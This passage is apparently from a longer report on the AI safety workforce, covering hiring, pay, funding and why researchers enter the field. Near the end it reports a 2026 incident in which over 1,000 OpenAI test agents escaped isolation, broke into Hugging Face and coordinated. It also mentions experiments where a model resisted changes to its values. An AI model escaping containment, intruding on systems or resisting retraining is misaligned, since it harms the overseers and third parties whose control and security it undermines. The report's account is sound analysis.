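Research managers could relieve some of this pressure. They look after a team's projects and people, and they don't have to be outstanding researchers. But good ones are particularly hard to find, partly because most training programmes select for research ability and many of their fellows would rather do research. Senior operations staff are scarce for similar reasons. An organisation that lacks someone to manage its finances, contracts and recruitment may have to postpone hiring researchers. Vacancies for generalists often attract hundreds of applicants, but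 almost none suit the employer because few have both work experience and knowledge of AI safety.

Nearly half of the AI company vacancies on 80,000 Hours' job board required information security skills, according to an analysis that the spring review cites, but very few programmes train people in AI security. Governance employers have less freedom in whom they hire, since a government job may require citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree, and many posts are in Washington or Brussels.

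Nonprofits and governments also compete with AI companies for researchers. 세계일보, a South Korean newspaper, found that Anthropic was advertising $350,000 to $500,000 for alignment researchers. OpenAI offered $380,000 to $500,000, plus shares, for work on reducing extreme risks. METR, a nonprofit, pays salaries close to these but can't offer shares, and few other nonprofits pay as well. METR's president, Chris Painter, thinks more company employees might join if there were clear rules for auditing AI models.

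Someone who moves from one safety organisation to another doesn't increase the number of people in the field. In a forum discussion, a person involved in METR's hiring estimated that only two or three of its staff had previously held full-time technical safety jobs. A critic replied that he recognised about half the names from four to eight years around the field. Both could be right, since people can spend years on part-time projects or looking for work before they get a full-time job. If so, METR hired people who were already interested in the field but had no full-time job in it.

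### What LinkedIn's 91% measures

Demand for safety staff seems to be growing quickly. LinkedIn's chief executive, Daniel Shapero, said at a conference in late September 2026 that AI safety vacancies had risen by 91% in a year. For comparison, LinkedIn reported in August that all AI vacancies in the United States had roughly doubled since 2023, or grown about 26% a year if the doubling took three years.

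LinkedIn's category is much broader than the field McAleese counts, because it covers building safeguards into products as well as technical research and policy. Exame's *IA cria nova frente de trabalho* (2026) gives the example of checking whether a chatbot reveals confidential information. The jobs listed in InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026) include a Google post on child and family safety and a compliance post at Meta. People in these jobs prevent real harm, but most don't study catastrophic risk.

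The number of open vacancies can also rise without any increase in hiring if employers take longer to fill each post. The 91% is good evidence that companies want more people for work they call AI safety, but much weaker evidence of how many openings there are for someone who has just finished MATS.

### Money and the people who give it out

METR can raise more money than it can spend on suitable staff, but a new organisation or an independent researcher often has to persuade a grantmaker first. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimated in 2026 that only 30 to 60 people worldwide worked on AI safety grants, and that together they distributed hundreds of millions of dollars a year. He said these grantmakers leave promising opportunities unfunded because they lack the time to assess them.

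Most of the philanthropic money probably comes from a single funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which avoids some kinds of project. Applicants it turns down have few other places to apply. In about a year, Coefficient Giving tripled its technical safety team and Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten. But funders also struggle to recruit, because experienced researchers who could judge proposals well would usually have to give up valuable research to do it. Funders therefore often hire young people and give them time to learn.

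Extra donations may therefore take a while to create extra jobs. A grantmaker has to find and assess a project, the project needs someone to lead it, and that person has to compete for scarce senior staff. Money helps fastest when a capable person is already waiting for it, such as a fellow with a good project and a mentor willing to continue.

### People who leave

Nobody seems to have measured how many people leave AI safety each year. The 80% figure from MATS implies that one in five of its earlier alumni left or never took up the work, but it doesn't show when or why. The compiler of the 647 profiles estimated that about 30 people, or 4.5%, worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams. Some presumably now do capabilities research, although he didn't count them separately.

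People who leave an AI safety organisation may still work on the subject. *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (Shapira, 2026) recounts that Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse spent a year as a communications officer at Britain's AI Security Institute, then left so that she could speak freely. She still writes about AI safety, but a count of people in the field would miss her if it included only organisations' staff.

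Whole teams can leave alignment research together. In September 2023, Ought, a nonprofit that did alignment research, spun off Elicit, a company that makes a research tool, and most of Ought's staff moved there. A headcount limited to alignment research would have excluded them from that month on. The contractor who counted organisations for MATS wondered how Ought's donors felt about the move. A friend of Elicit's founders replied that the donors were probably pleased, since the tool helps people reason better and Ought recovered most of what it had spent.

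### Do AI tools reduce the need for juniors?

Junior researchers do much of the programming and routine experimentation, which AI tools now do well. The spring review concludes that recent progress in AI has already shifted demand towards senior people and will probably keep reducing the need for juniors.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the estimate. The study doesn't measure hiring, but a speedup could affect hiring. A team whose researchers get twice as much done might need fewer juniors, or it might start projects that it previously couldn't staff.

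CBS News' *This is the fastest-growing job for young workers, LinkedIn says* reports that entry-level hiring in the wider American labour market fell by 6% in the winter of 2025–26 compared with a year earlier, but that "AI engineer" was the fastest-growing job title among young workers. AI engineers could move into technical safety research.

AI tools could help juniors if supervision is the main limit. A junior who can ask a model to find a bug or explain a method needs less of a mentor's time, so each mentor could take on more people. The tools help less where the mentor's main job is to decide which experiments are worth doing and whether to believe the results. Those skills take longer to learn, and a junior who leaves the routine work to a model may get less practice at them.

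For now, the clearest change is that programmes for experienced people have appeared alongside those for juniors. Examples include the residencies at MATS and Anthropic, and M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. Organisations still train newcomers. Anthropic, which already relies heavily on its own models for research, expanded its fellowship in 2026 and doesn't require applicants to have an AI industry background.

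## Why do people enter the field?

People in AI safety can usually say how they found the field, and several organisations have collected their answers. There is much less evidence on why the danger from AI mattered to them, or why they chose one job over another. Their accounts suggest that many worried about catastrophe for years, but that the worry led to a career only after they met people already working in the field.

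Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discovered the field at 14 through Eliezer Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. At university he still expected to go into finance and thought AI safety "kind of weird and vague". A call with 80,000 Hours convinced him that he could try the work before he was sure about it, so he turned down a job at a trading firm for a year of safety internships. He then got a job at Anthropic, where he found that interpretability suited him. His story is one of several in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving who admits picking them partly to make a case for field-building.

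### How people find the field

Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey is the most informative. It covered people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, including staff at AI companies and promising people early in their careers. The funder had run a similar survey in 2020. The 2023 survey was by invitation only and went mostly to people the funder or its advisers already knew (Rose, *Introduction & Takeaways*). Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* drew about ten times as many respondents from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Recruiting and training organisations have also surveyed the people they helped, including 80,000 Hours in 2022 and MATS in 2025.

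| Survey | Respondents | What they had to name | Main answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, Rose | 217 | what most increased the good they expected to do | organisations got about 40% of the credit, specific people 30%, writing 15%, groups 10% |
| 2020, Rethink Priorities | roughly 2,000 | what most helped them have a positive impact | personal contacts 38.7%, 80,000 Hours website 37.1% |
| 2022, 80,000 Hours | its own users | the most influential resource for their career plans | 80,000 Hours 61% |
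| 2023, *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* | 329 | the four main influences on their careers, with no list to choose from | university groups 25%, 80,000 Hours 20%, effective altruism conferences 12%, Yudkowsky's writing 11% |
| 2025, MATS | 123 alumni | how MATS had helped them | research skill 32 people, stronger résumé 30, contacts 24, a mentor's reference 21 |

Only the MATS survey is recent. The 2023 survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the 2020 surveys cover an even earlier cohort. Rethink Priorities also surveyed many people with no connection to AI. Almost a third of its respondents credited GiveWell, which recommends charities that mostly work on global health.

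The 2023 percentages are easy to misread. Each person could list four influences, so the 329 respondents could give about 1,300 answers, and the 82 mentions of a university group are only about 6% of that possible total. Someone who named a group may also have named a book, a friend and an online course, and the answer doesn't show which was decisive. The published list includes only organisations, programmes, groups and writers, and omits other answers respondents gave, such as a partner or their own curiosity. It therefore can't show how many people became interested because an AI system impressed or frightened them.

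Friends and acquaintances seem to matter at every stage. Coefficient Giving's staff reviewed the life stories from their 2020 survey and found that a personal contact had played some part in 36% of first encounters with effective altruism or related ideas. Respondents first heard of these ideas at age 20, on average. A few did so in a class, and all but one of those classes were in philosophy.

### How far to trust the answers

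The organisations that ran these surveys had often helped to recruit the people who answered them. In 2023, 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving's team was funding. The team had found some respondents through those same organisations, and respondents who knew the team was running the survey may have been thinking of its grants when they answered. The team says it tries to correct for this when it uses the results. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites the survey less carefully, as showing that "over 60%" of several hundred people in the field credited a field-building project. The figure was 60%, and some respondents hadn't yet started work in the field.

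MATS (2026) has a similar problem with its alumni. It warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer, and suggests treating the results as an upper bound. MATS also writes in its summary that contacts and credentials mattered more than skill, but in its figures skill ranks first by two people. There were too few answers for either ranking to mean much.

Nearly all the respondents had stayed in the field. Rose calls the 2020 results primarily data about success stories, because the survey captured very little about people who started towards this work and then turned away. Suppose a student group attracts 100 people. Ten enter the field and are grateful, while 20 leave with a lasting dislike of it. A survey of the field would include the ten but none of the 20.

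People may also remember principled reasons more readily than selfish ones, and applicants have an incentive to give principled ones. MATS wants fellows who come to AI safety for what it considers the right reasons. It asks applicants to rank the risks from AI and scores each ranking by how closely it matches a reference order. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* covers about 2,200 people who applied for summer 2026. Of the fifth with the highest scores, 15.1% made it onto a mentor's list, compared with 3.8% of the fifth with the lowest. The high scorers may have been stronger researchers, but an applicant who mainly wants the stipend still has a reason to learn the expected order. The score predicts selection only modestly, since applicants on a mentor's list outscored those who weren't about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

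The personal accounts are franker than this might suggest. Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research, a nonprofit, thinks he probably owes his job to a conversation in a hot tub at a student retreat. Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI, credits fellow students who kept reminding him to apply for things. People who wanted to look principled would probably have left these details out, but the accounts may still omit ambition, which is harder to admit than luck.

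Asking people soon after an event, with separate questions about beliefs and actions, would give better evidence. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* describes interviews with AI researchers that used this method. Five to six months after each conversation, the interviewer emailed the researcher to ask whether it had had a lasting effect on their beliefs and whether it had led to any new actions in their work. A person's beliefs can change without their actions changing, and a list of career influences can't show that difference.

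### Why they care

Hardly anyone has published survey results on which arguments persuaded people to enter the field. A commenter on *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights* mentions a survey of 70 people on roughly that subject ("what converted you"), but offers the results only privately. The other evidence is individual accounts, in which fear of catastrophe is common. Marius Hobbhahn received a copy of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of machines that are smarter than people, in his first week at university in 2015. He spent years training for safety work. He then decided that the biggest danger was a model that only pretends to share its makers' goals, and that nobody was testing for it, so he founded Apollo Research to do so.

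Fear of AI alone rarely led people into the field. Max Nadeau, now a grantmaker, believed in high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime, but didn't know that anyone was working to make it safe. Kaufman had long thought that superintelligence would be frightening but expected it after his death. He changed his mind as language models improved. At the time he belonged to a Harvard student group where he made most of his close friends, and he doubts that he would have taken a safety career seriously without them. Both the better models and the deliberately organised group influenced him, and he couldn't easily say how much each mattered.

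Many people who entered the field through effective altruism felt a duty to do good before they began to worry about AI. Catherine Brewer, who makes grants for AI governance, found 80,000 Hours while looking for career advice online before university. She became interested in AI safety only after arguing about it with friends in Oxford's effective altruism group. Aric Floyd, who presents videos about AI risk, started by looking for the most effective charities, and a workshop in 2022 convinced him that AI was a serious danger. If someone had persuaded either of them that another problem was more urgent, they might well have worked on that instead.

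A personality and opinion survey of about 125 alignment researchers, reported in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024), gives some support to this picture of duty and worry. Respondents valued compassion highly and tradition little, and scored above the general population for neuroticism, a tendency towards negative emotions. Berg and colleagues suggest that this tendency may help draw people to AI safety, but the work could also make people anxious. The surveyors also gave $40 to AI safety organisations for each eligible respondent, an incentive that appeals most to people who already care about the cause.

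Curiosity seems to have brought in fewer people. One machine-learning professor who took up alignment before it was popular recalls being surprised that so few AI researchers found it interesting for its own sake. He says most of them arrived from about 2020, when alignment methods turned out to make language models more useful. Interpretability may be an exception, because its puzzles can absorb researchers who don't expect a catastrophe. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes a 2024 paper in which the academics Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked that people also enter interpretability because students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and there is free pizza.

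### Why they take the job

Money can determine whether someone who already cares about AI safety chooses it over other work, even if money isn't their motive. Hobbhahn says that personal grants removed his worries about giving up a stable career and left him with "no excuse" not to do what he already wanted. They also encouraged him, because somebody had judged him good enough to fund.

Career prospects matter too. Almost as many MATS alumni credited the programme with a stronger résumé as with better research skills. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, an applicant to the latest round cites the programme's reputation and its record of impressive research as the specific reasons for applying. Such motives are compatible with a sense of mission, since a person who wants to prevent a catastrophe also needs a résumé that gets them hired. *MATS alumni impact analysis*, an older survey,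 also found that 63% of fellows had met a research collaborator through MATS, and that 46% of alumni still wanted more such contacts. However, the survey answers describe what people gained from the programme, which may not be why they joined.

The sacrifices people make are better evidence of their motives than the reasons they give. Economists have studied scientists' motives by comparing the job offers that one person receives, which removes differences in ability between people, and have found that many scientists accept lower pay for jobs that let them do and publish research. This method is hard to apply to AI safety because people may accept lower pay for reasons other than safety. Transformer reports that the average computer science PhD stipend is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, so a doctoral student who could have worked there gives up a lot of income. But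 the student may do so for the freedom to choose a topic, and might give up as much to study something unrelated to safety.

The cleanest comparison would be between a safety offer and a capabilities offer to the same person from the same company. If she turned down $500,000 a year to work on capabilities and accepted $400,000 to work on safety, she gave up $100,000 a year for the mission, or at least for research she liked more. If both jobs paid the same, her choice would show which work she preferred but not how much pay she would give up for it. Nobody seems to have published data on such pairs of offers.

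### Are newer entrants less worried about extinction?

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* says that many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023, whereas newcomers now more often encounter it directly. This is the impression of a funder who is well placed to judge, and it suggests that fewer entrants start from a general duty to do good. They don't necessarily fear extinction less, because a student who first hears of AI safety from a news story about rogue agents may be more frightened than one who worked through a philosophical argument in 2018.

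The professor who saw his colleagues in academic machine learning take up alignment around 2020 says that most of them weren't seriously engaged with the risk of extinction. They usually thought that AI had an alignment problem but that it didn't threaten human survival. In 2021 and 2022, more of them told him they were seriously worried. By his account, some researchers entered the field for practical reasons and became worried later, so the same person would answer a survey differently depending on when they took it.

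Researchers from different disciplines may disagree less than expected about the danger. Bo and colleagues asked people in technical, social and governance research to rate four risks, including human extinction and the erosion of human skills. The groups gave similar ratings of how serious the risks were, and differed only in that governance researchers thought the harms were closer. But all the respondents had chosen to work on AI safety or ethics, and the researchers asked them what they thought of the risks, not why they entered the field.

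None of these surveys gives separate results for security engineers or civil servants. Some of these workers may never have decided to enter the field, since a security engineer at an AI company or an official in a technology ministry can take on safety duties in a job they already hold. They might have no particular view on extinction. The broad job category behind LinkedIn's 91% rise probably includes many of them.

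Selection by fellowships could also hide a change in motives. If MATS receives more applications from people who mainly want to work in AI, but continues to favour those who rank the risks as it does, its fellows will seem as committed as before even though its applicants have changed. One internal memo argues for filtering more aggressively on commitment to AI safety, which suggests that some people at MATS think selection hasn't been strict enough. Newer entrants are probably a more mixed group than those before 2020, but nobody has surveyed both groups using the same question about motives.

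### What puts people off

Some people who care about AI safety don't want to work for the companies that build the most powerful AI systems. One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* hopes that few recent recruits will join AI companies, and calls this "a plus not a minus". Limits on publication are another reason for caution. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched research papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. About two-thirds of the researchers Berg and colleagues surveyed supported pausing or slowing AI development, but the sample included staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, so unease about the AI race doesn't stop everyone from working at these companies.

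Some people also enter the field despite doubts about whether the work helps. Most of the same respondents were doing alignment research even though they didn't believe it was on track to solve the problem. Respondents also tended to disagree that researchers should avoid alignment work that might advance capabilities. People with stronger doubts may never have entered the field. 80,000 Hours reports that some critics think the field has done more harm than good, for example by speeding up AI development by drawing attention to its economic potential, or by linking AI safety with liberal politics.

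The community puts some people off. Saphra, who studies interpretability, told Transformer that academics used to be as suspicious of AI safety as they would be of someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Even among the successful entrants in the 2020 survey, organisations and writing associated with the rationalists, a community that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking, tended to attract more negative comments than others. Rethink Priorities found that 13.2% of its respondents named personal contacts as a bad influence on their involvement in effective altruism. Contacts were both the most common complaint and the most common source of help, partly because nearly everyone in the movement has some.

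Students also depend on advisers who may not share their interests. One doctoral student told Bo and colleagues of an adviser who only wanted to improve benchmark scores and achieve human-level AI. The student planned to include the questions they thought important in a thesis that still looked like ordinary AI research. In the early years of alignment, professors told other students that the subject was a waste of time, and some of those students presumably believed it and worked on something else.

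80,000 Hours thinks people rarely give up on AI safety after one bad impression, but concedes that those who never get involved are hard to survey. It also thinks the most capable people may be the easiest to discourage, because they have high standards and good alternatives.

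## Does interest grow on its own as AI improves?

The case for default growth, meaning growth without advocacy or field-building, predates ChatGPT. In 2019, Bergal and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, interviewed five researchers who were relatively optimistic about the safety of advanced AI (Bergal 2020, *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*). Four of them, Rohin Shah, Paul Christiano, Adam Gleave and the economist Robin Hanson, doubted that AI would go suddenly from harmless to overwhelming. They thought the safety problem would be easier to solve once people knew more about powerful systems, and expected ordinary machine-learning researchers to work on it as evidence of danger built up.

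Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, estimated in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* that there is a roughly 90% chance advanced AI won't cause human extinction by working against people, even if longtermists do nothing more to prevent it. Longtermists, who included many early AI safety researchers, think that protecting the far future is among the most important things anyone can do now. Shah was counting on other people to do the safety work, because nobody wants to build a system that turns against its makers.

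He said the guess was extremely rough, and it still leaves a 10% chance of extinction from this one cause. AI Impacts had also chosen its interviewees for their optimism, so their agreement doesn't show what most researchers thought. At least one of them now sounds much less optimistic. In autumn 2026 Mother Jones quoted Christiano, who was by then on OpenAI's board but speaking for himself, as seeing a reasonable chance that a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or topple the government within six months.

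### Four ways better AI could bring people in

When McAleese counted the field's researchers in 2022, he expected their number to keep growing because of more funding, more interest and more tractable problems. These reasons and the arguments from the interviews suggest four ways better AI could enlarge the field without anyone recruiting for it.

When the most famous AI systems played board games, people had to follow an abstract argument to believe that a machine might one day outwit humanity. McAleese thought the danger would become easier to imagine as AI came closer to human abilities, so more people would want to work on safety and researchers would find it easier to get grants.

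Unsafe AI products lose money. A bank won't buy a customer-service agent that gives away account details, so a company that wants to sell to banks needs staff who can prevent this. McAleese expected AI companies to pay for more safety research as their products became more valuable. He also counted on donations from effective altruists, but growth funded that way doesn't happen on its own, since the donors were deliberately trying to enlarge the field.

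Better AI systems make new safety experiments possible. Researchers can't learn much about whether models would resist retraining by studying a model too simple to understand what retraining is. In a December 2025 interview with Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Shah discussed experiments by Anthropic in which a model tried to protect its existing values from being changed. He has also argued that more powerful systems will be easier to interpret, because they will pick out the same features of the world that people do. If so, researchers who want results will find more of them in safety research.

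When an AI system misbehaves in public, it attracts attention and gives people evidence they can judge without reading any philosophy. *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* reports that Shah was optimistic largely because he expected AI to develop gradually, with researchers correcting safety problems as they came up. AI Impacts notes that he had more faith in such corrections than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did.

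These mechanisms would bring in different people, and their effects would show up in different data:

| Mechanism | Who would enter | What should rise |
|---|---|---|
| Danger is easier to imagine | people who worry about AI | concern in surveys, then applications |
| Unsafe products lose money | people whom companies hire or reassign | vacancies and company safety teams |
| Experiments become possible | researchers looking for good topics | papers that need capable models |
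| Failures attract attention | people alarmed by a particular event | applications soon after the event |

### Why interest might not become research

Competition between AI companies could draw much of the extra interest away from safety. Researchers interviewed for NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried about* (2026) said the leading companies focus on racing to build more capable systems while safety falls behind. Companies that fear their rivals each have a reason to put their best engineers on the next model.

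Fear of AI can even lead more people to work on capabilities. Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic after working at OpenAI, resigned in September 2026 and explained why in a series of posts (Financial Express, *‘I resigned from Anthropic’*, 2026). He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe no other company will act responsibly, so they feel they have to get there first. If he is right, someone who becomes more worried about AI could respond by helping to build it.

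Commercial pressure also leaves some dangers unaddressed. Customers will pay to avoid harms they would notice and suffer themselves, but they have much less reason to pay for protection against harm to strangers, or against a model that behaves well until it is too powerful to stop. A company could satisfy every customer without employing anyone to study either danger.

Other researchers' disdain for the topic kept some people out of AI safety for years. The machine-learning professor who saw his colleagues take up alignment around 2020 recalls that AI researchers used to be openly hostile to talk of extinction. Even when more of them began to worry, some only hinted at it until they knew how he would react. He thought this taboo was holding back awareness, so he started what became the 2023 public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. By his account, private worry grew as AI improved,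 but making that worry respectable took deliberate effort.

Interest could also come too late. Christiano argued that researchers usually solve clean algorithmic problems within ten years or prove them impossible. Shah agreed, but he doubted that AI safety was that kind of problem, because nobody can state it without vague ideas such as what a system is "trying" to do. A messier problem may take longer, and new researchers also take time to train. Someone who became worried about AI in September 2026 might start a fellowship in the middle of 2027 and need several more years before they could supervise anyone else. According to Mother Jones, most people in the field who fear the most extreme risks think these are probably a few years away. If interest is left to grow on its own, the field might eventually have enough researchers but still not have enough experienced ones in time.

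Better AI may also drive some people out. Political fights over AI and the strain of thinking about catastrophe can exhaust people just as their work becomes more important. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 to write and study poetry, warning that the "world is in peril." If the same news attracts newcomers and wears out experienced staff, the number of researchers could rise while the field loses the people who are hardest to replace.

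### What AI researchers told surveyors

If AI's dangers become easier to imagine as it improves, AI researchers should have become more supportive of safety research. Two surveys suggest that they did. In 2016, 47% of the researchers who responded thought AI safety should be a higher priority, and in 2019, 68% did. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports the second survey, which was sent to 3,030 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 524 answered at least some of the questions.

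The definition of safety research changed between the surveys, and Zhang and colleagues warn that this may explain the increase. The 2016 survey defined it as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI rather than improving its capabilities, and gave research on long-term existential risk as one example. The 2019 survey described it as making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at behaving as their operators intend, which even a researcher who dismissed the risk of extinction could want more of.

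Other answers from 2019 suggest that many respondents were thinking of everyday harms. They rated bias in criminal justice, the safety of self-driving cars and data privacy among the most important issues for the next ten years. They gave less weight than the American public did to "value alignment", which the survey defined as making AI systems safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values.

Only 15% of respondents said they were very familiar with safety research, which the survey explained as having worked on it. Even if all of them were among the 68% who wanted it to have a higher priority, more than half of all respondents wanted more safety research but had never done any. This is a large gap, since the 2019 definition was so broad that many would have qualified by working on robustness.

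The surveys can't show that attitudes changed on their own, either. Amodei and colleagues published their technical agenda in 2016, and companies, governments and campaigners issued dozens of sets of AI principles in the two years before the second survey. Both surveys also came before most researchers had used a capable language model, so they can't show how ChatGPT affected opinion.

The professor's memories suggest that in the years just before ChatGPT, interest was growing on its own as AI improved. Colleagues told him of their fears in 2021 and 2022, after seeing what GPT-3 could do but before his statement appeared. His evidence is limited, though, because worried researchers had more reason than others to seek him out.

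According to Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue*, MIT asked 272 experts about 24 categories of risk from AI for a 2026 survey. The experts thought 18 of the categories each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe before 2030. But "catastrophe" included $100 billion in losses as well as a million deaths, so an expert could agree without fearing for human survival. In September 2026, Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun* still described the belief that AI will lead to extinction as a fringe opinion among industry experts.

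### Why the jump after 2023 doesn't settle it

Silva found that AI safety's share of papers at ten conferences rose most between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.0%. AI ethics papers made up roughly 5% to 7% of the total at the same conferences from 2020 to 2025, and safety overtook ethics in 2025.

ChatGPT drew attention to all kinds of harm from AI, including bias and loss of privacy, so if general attention explained the growth of safety research, ethics research should have gained about as much. The number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, but because the conferences also grew, their share rose only from 4.6% to 6.0%. Something else must have helped safety research, perhaps the commercial value of making chatbots behave, new money for safety research, or warnings about extinction. Part of the difference also comes from Silva's rules, under which most work on attacking or constraining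 chatbots counts as safety.

The timing doesn't show which of these mattered most, because annual figures can't separate events a few months apart. A paper accepted in 2024 usually describes work from 2023, and several events around then could have brought people into the field. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the statement on extinction appeared in May 2023, and Britain founded what is now the AI Security Institute later that year.

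The events also affected one another. ChatGPT made the statement newsworthy, and the statement gave people impressed by ChatGPT a reason to worry about its successors. Suppose a new AI system alone would have brought 50 people into the field, a campaign alone would also have brought 50, and together they brought 300. Then 200 of the 300 came because both happened, and they can't be attributed to either one alone.

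The topics of the new papers are more informative than their dates. Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72% of the safety papers in Silva's data. Capable models make all three easier to research, and companies can use red-teaming and alignment training to fix their products. Very few papers deal with deception or dangerous capabilities, and 37% of the safety papers mention no harm in their abstracts. This suggests that commercial usefulness and easier experiments did more to increase the number of papers than fear of catastrophe did. The evidence is not conclusive, because researchers who fear catastrophe may not mention it in their abstracts, and people who study deception often publish online instead of at conferences.

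Comparing countries would be a better test. New AI systems reach many countries at about the same time, but some countries have far more advocacy for AI safety, such as student groups, courses and grants. Safety's share of papers might, for example, rise from 1% to 5% in countries with a lot of advocacy and from 1% to 4% in countries with hardly any. Better AI, along with anything else the countries have in common, could then account for three points of the four-point rise in the first group, and advocacy for about one.

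Such a comparison could make advocacy look more effective than it is, because field-builders tend to work where people are already interested. It could also understate the effect, since researchers in a country without student groups can still read the same websites and copy topics that advocacy made fashionable elsewhere.

Another comparison would involve statisticians, control engineers and computer security researchers, who all have skills that are useful for AI safety. If better AI is enough to attract people, some of them should have started to publish on safety without having held a safety fellowship or a grant from a safety funder. Their CVs and the acknowledgements in their papers would show how many have done so. Nobody seems to have made either comparison.

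### After the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for secret information they could use in the test, according to The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?* Investigators later found that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had escaped their isolation over several months and worked together. Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the investigators, said it felt like the attack was more than halfway to a full AI takeover, NPR reports.

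This was close to Shah's 2019 prediction that a visible failure would come before AI became powerful enough to cause an irreversible one. Some of the response fitted it too. Anthropic and Meta reviewed their own testing and reported breaches they hadn't known about. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition calling for a way to slow development. But outside researchers told NPR that OpenAI had known about other incidents and kept quiet, and a failure can't attract people to the field if nobody outside the company hears of it.

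#### Attention came later than the failure

The July incident alerted the industry, but the biggest rise in public attention came in September. Coxon published his posts on 8 September, and by 14 September they had more than 170 million views. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes the pollster David Shor as finding that AI gained as much importance to voters in a single week that autumn as in the whole previous year, which included the attack. Investigators had published more alarming details before Coxon's posts, but the public seems to have needed an insider to explain what the failure meant.

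Advocates were also well prepared. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a drive by people in AI safety to convince the public that superintelligent AI could end civilisation. One of them, Jeffrey Ladish, who founded the nonprofit Palisade Research, had decided that there was now plenty of research on the threat and the field needed people to explain it. He appeared in a viral video with Senator Bernie Sanders and in a documentary trailer that had 5.8 million views.

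The documentary came out in March, and its director, Daniel Roher, had expected it to have more impact. In September his friends and relatives started calling to ask how worried they should be, Hindustan Times reports. The film hadn't changed, so the attack and the resignation probably made people more willing to listen to a message that advocates had been repeating for years. Coxon's case is also mixed. He told NPR that his worries came from seeing at first hand how fast AI was improving, which fits the idea that interest grows on its own as AI improves, but he then set out to persuade other people.

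#### Did anyone enter the field because of it?

Public concern about AI does not necessarily lead people into safety research. In polling that Mowshowitz quotes, 64% of voters thought AI could threaten humanity's survival, yet AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues by importance. Very few of those voters could do safety research or would want to.

People who already work in AI are much more likely recruits, but signing a petition doesn't change their jobs. The petition eventually had more than 1,200 signatories, according to Semafor, including Anthropic's chief executive. The job changes that made the news were mostly departures. Coxon left the AI industry. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already progressing too fast. Resignations like these take people away from capabilities research, but they add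 to the safety field only if the person then takes a safety job.

Application numbers would be better evidence, but no programme seems to have published figures that cover the months since July. Several prominent programmes had closed applications or made their plans before the attack. MATS stopped taking applications for its autumn fellowship on 7 June and had already decided to run three fellowships a year. OpenAI (2026) announced its fellowship in April. *Apply to the Cambridge ERA AI Fellowship 2027* refers to the attack, but the deadline was 13 September, only five days after Coxon's posts.

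Someone who decided to change careers in late September may have found little to apply for. Larkin notes that many programmes had closed applications for the winter by October, and that applications open only briefly each year. Her list has grown since then, and now includes a course in Washington for technical people who want to move into policy. But its founders may have planned it before July, and a new programme doesn't prove that there are new applicants.

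The first good test will be the number of people who apply to programmes in 2027. If MATS received twice as many applications for summer 2027 as for summer 2026, the increase might have happened without the attack. To suggest that the attack had an effect, the increase would have to be larger than in earlier years, and larger than the increase for ordinary machine-learning jobs, since AI tools make it easier to apply for everything. Programmes could also ask applicants when they first considered working on AI safety, to distinguish people who had thought about it since 2023 and finally applied after the attack from people who had never heard of it before.

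Companies' customers reacted within days. An executive at Quest Software, a cybersecurity company, told Hindustan Times that customers who used to assume nobody would hack them were now preparing for an attack. The head of Ketryx, which sells compliance software to medical device makers, said that about half of his customers had raised worries about AI in a single week. His staff decided to review all their risk management systems. These reactions fit the commercial mechanism, although it first produces more work on security and reliability.

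### What kind of work grows by default?

Some critics think that the growth that happens on its own as AI improves favours the wrong kind of safety work. AI companies recruit more safety researchers to make their products behave as intended. This work is difficult and absorbing, and it matters more as the products become more powerful. The critics worry that it draws people away from the theoretical questions that first motivated the field, such as whether a highly capable system that pursues goals can be made to accept correction. If those questions turn out to be crucial, fewer people might be working on them when the answers are needed.

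Published research gives the critics some support. Only 37 of the 2,182 safety papers Silva examined were about agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. Nearly 94% of the safety papers relied on automated measurements, which suit problems that researchers can test on existing models.

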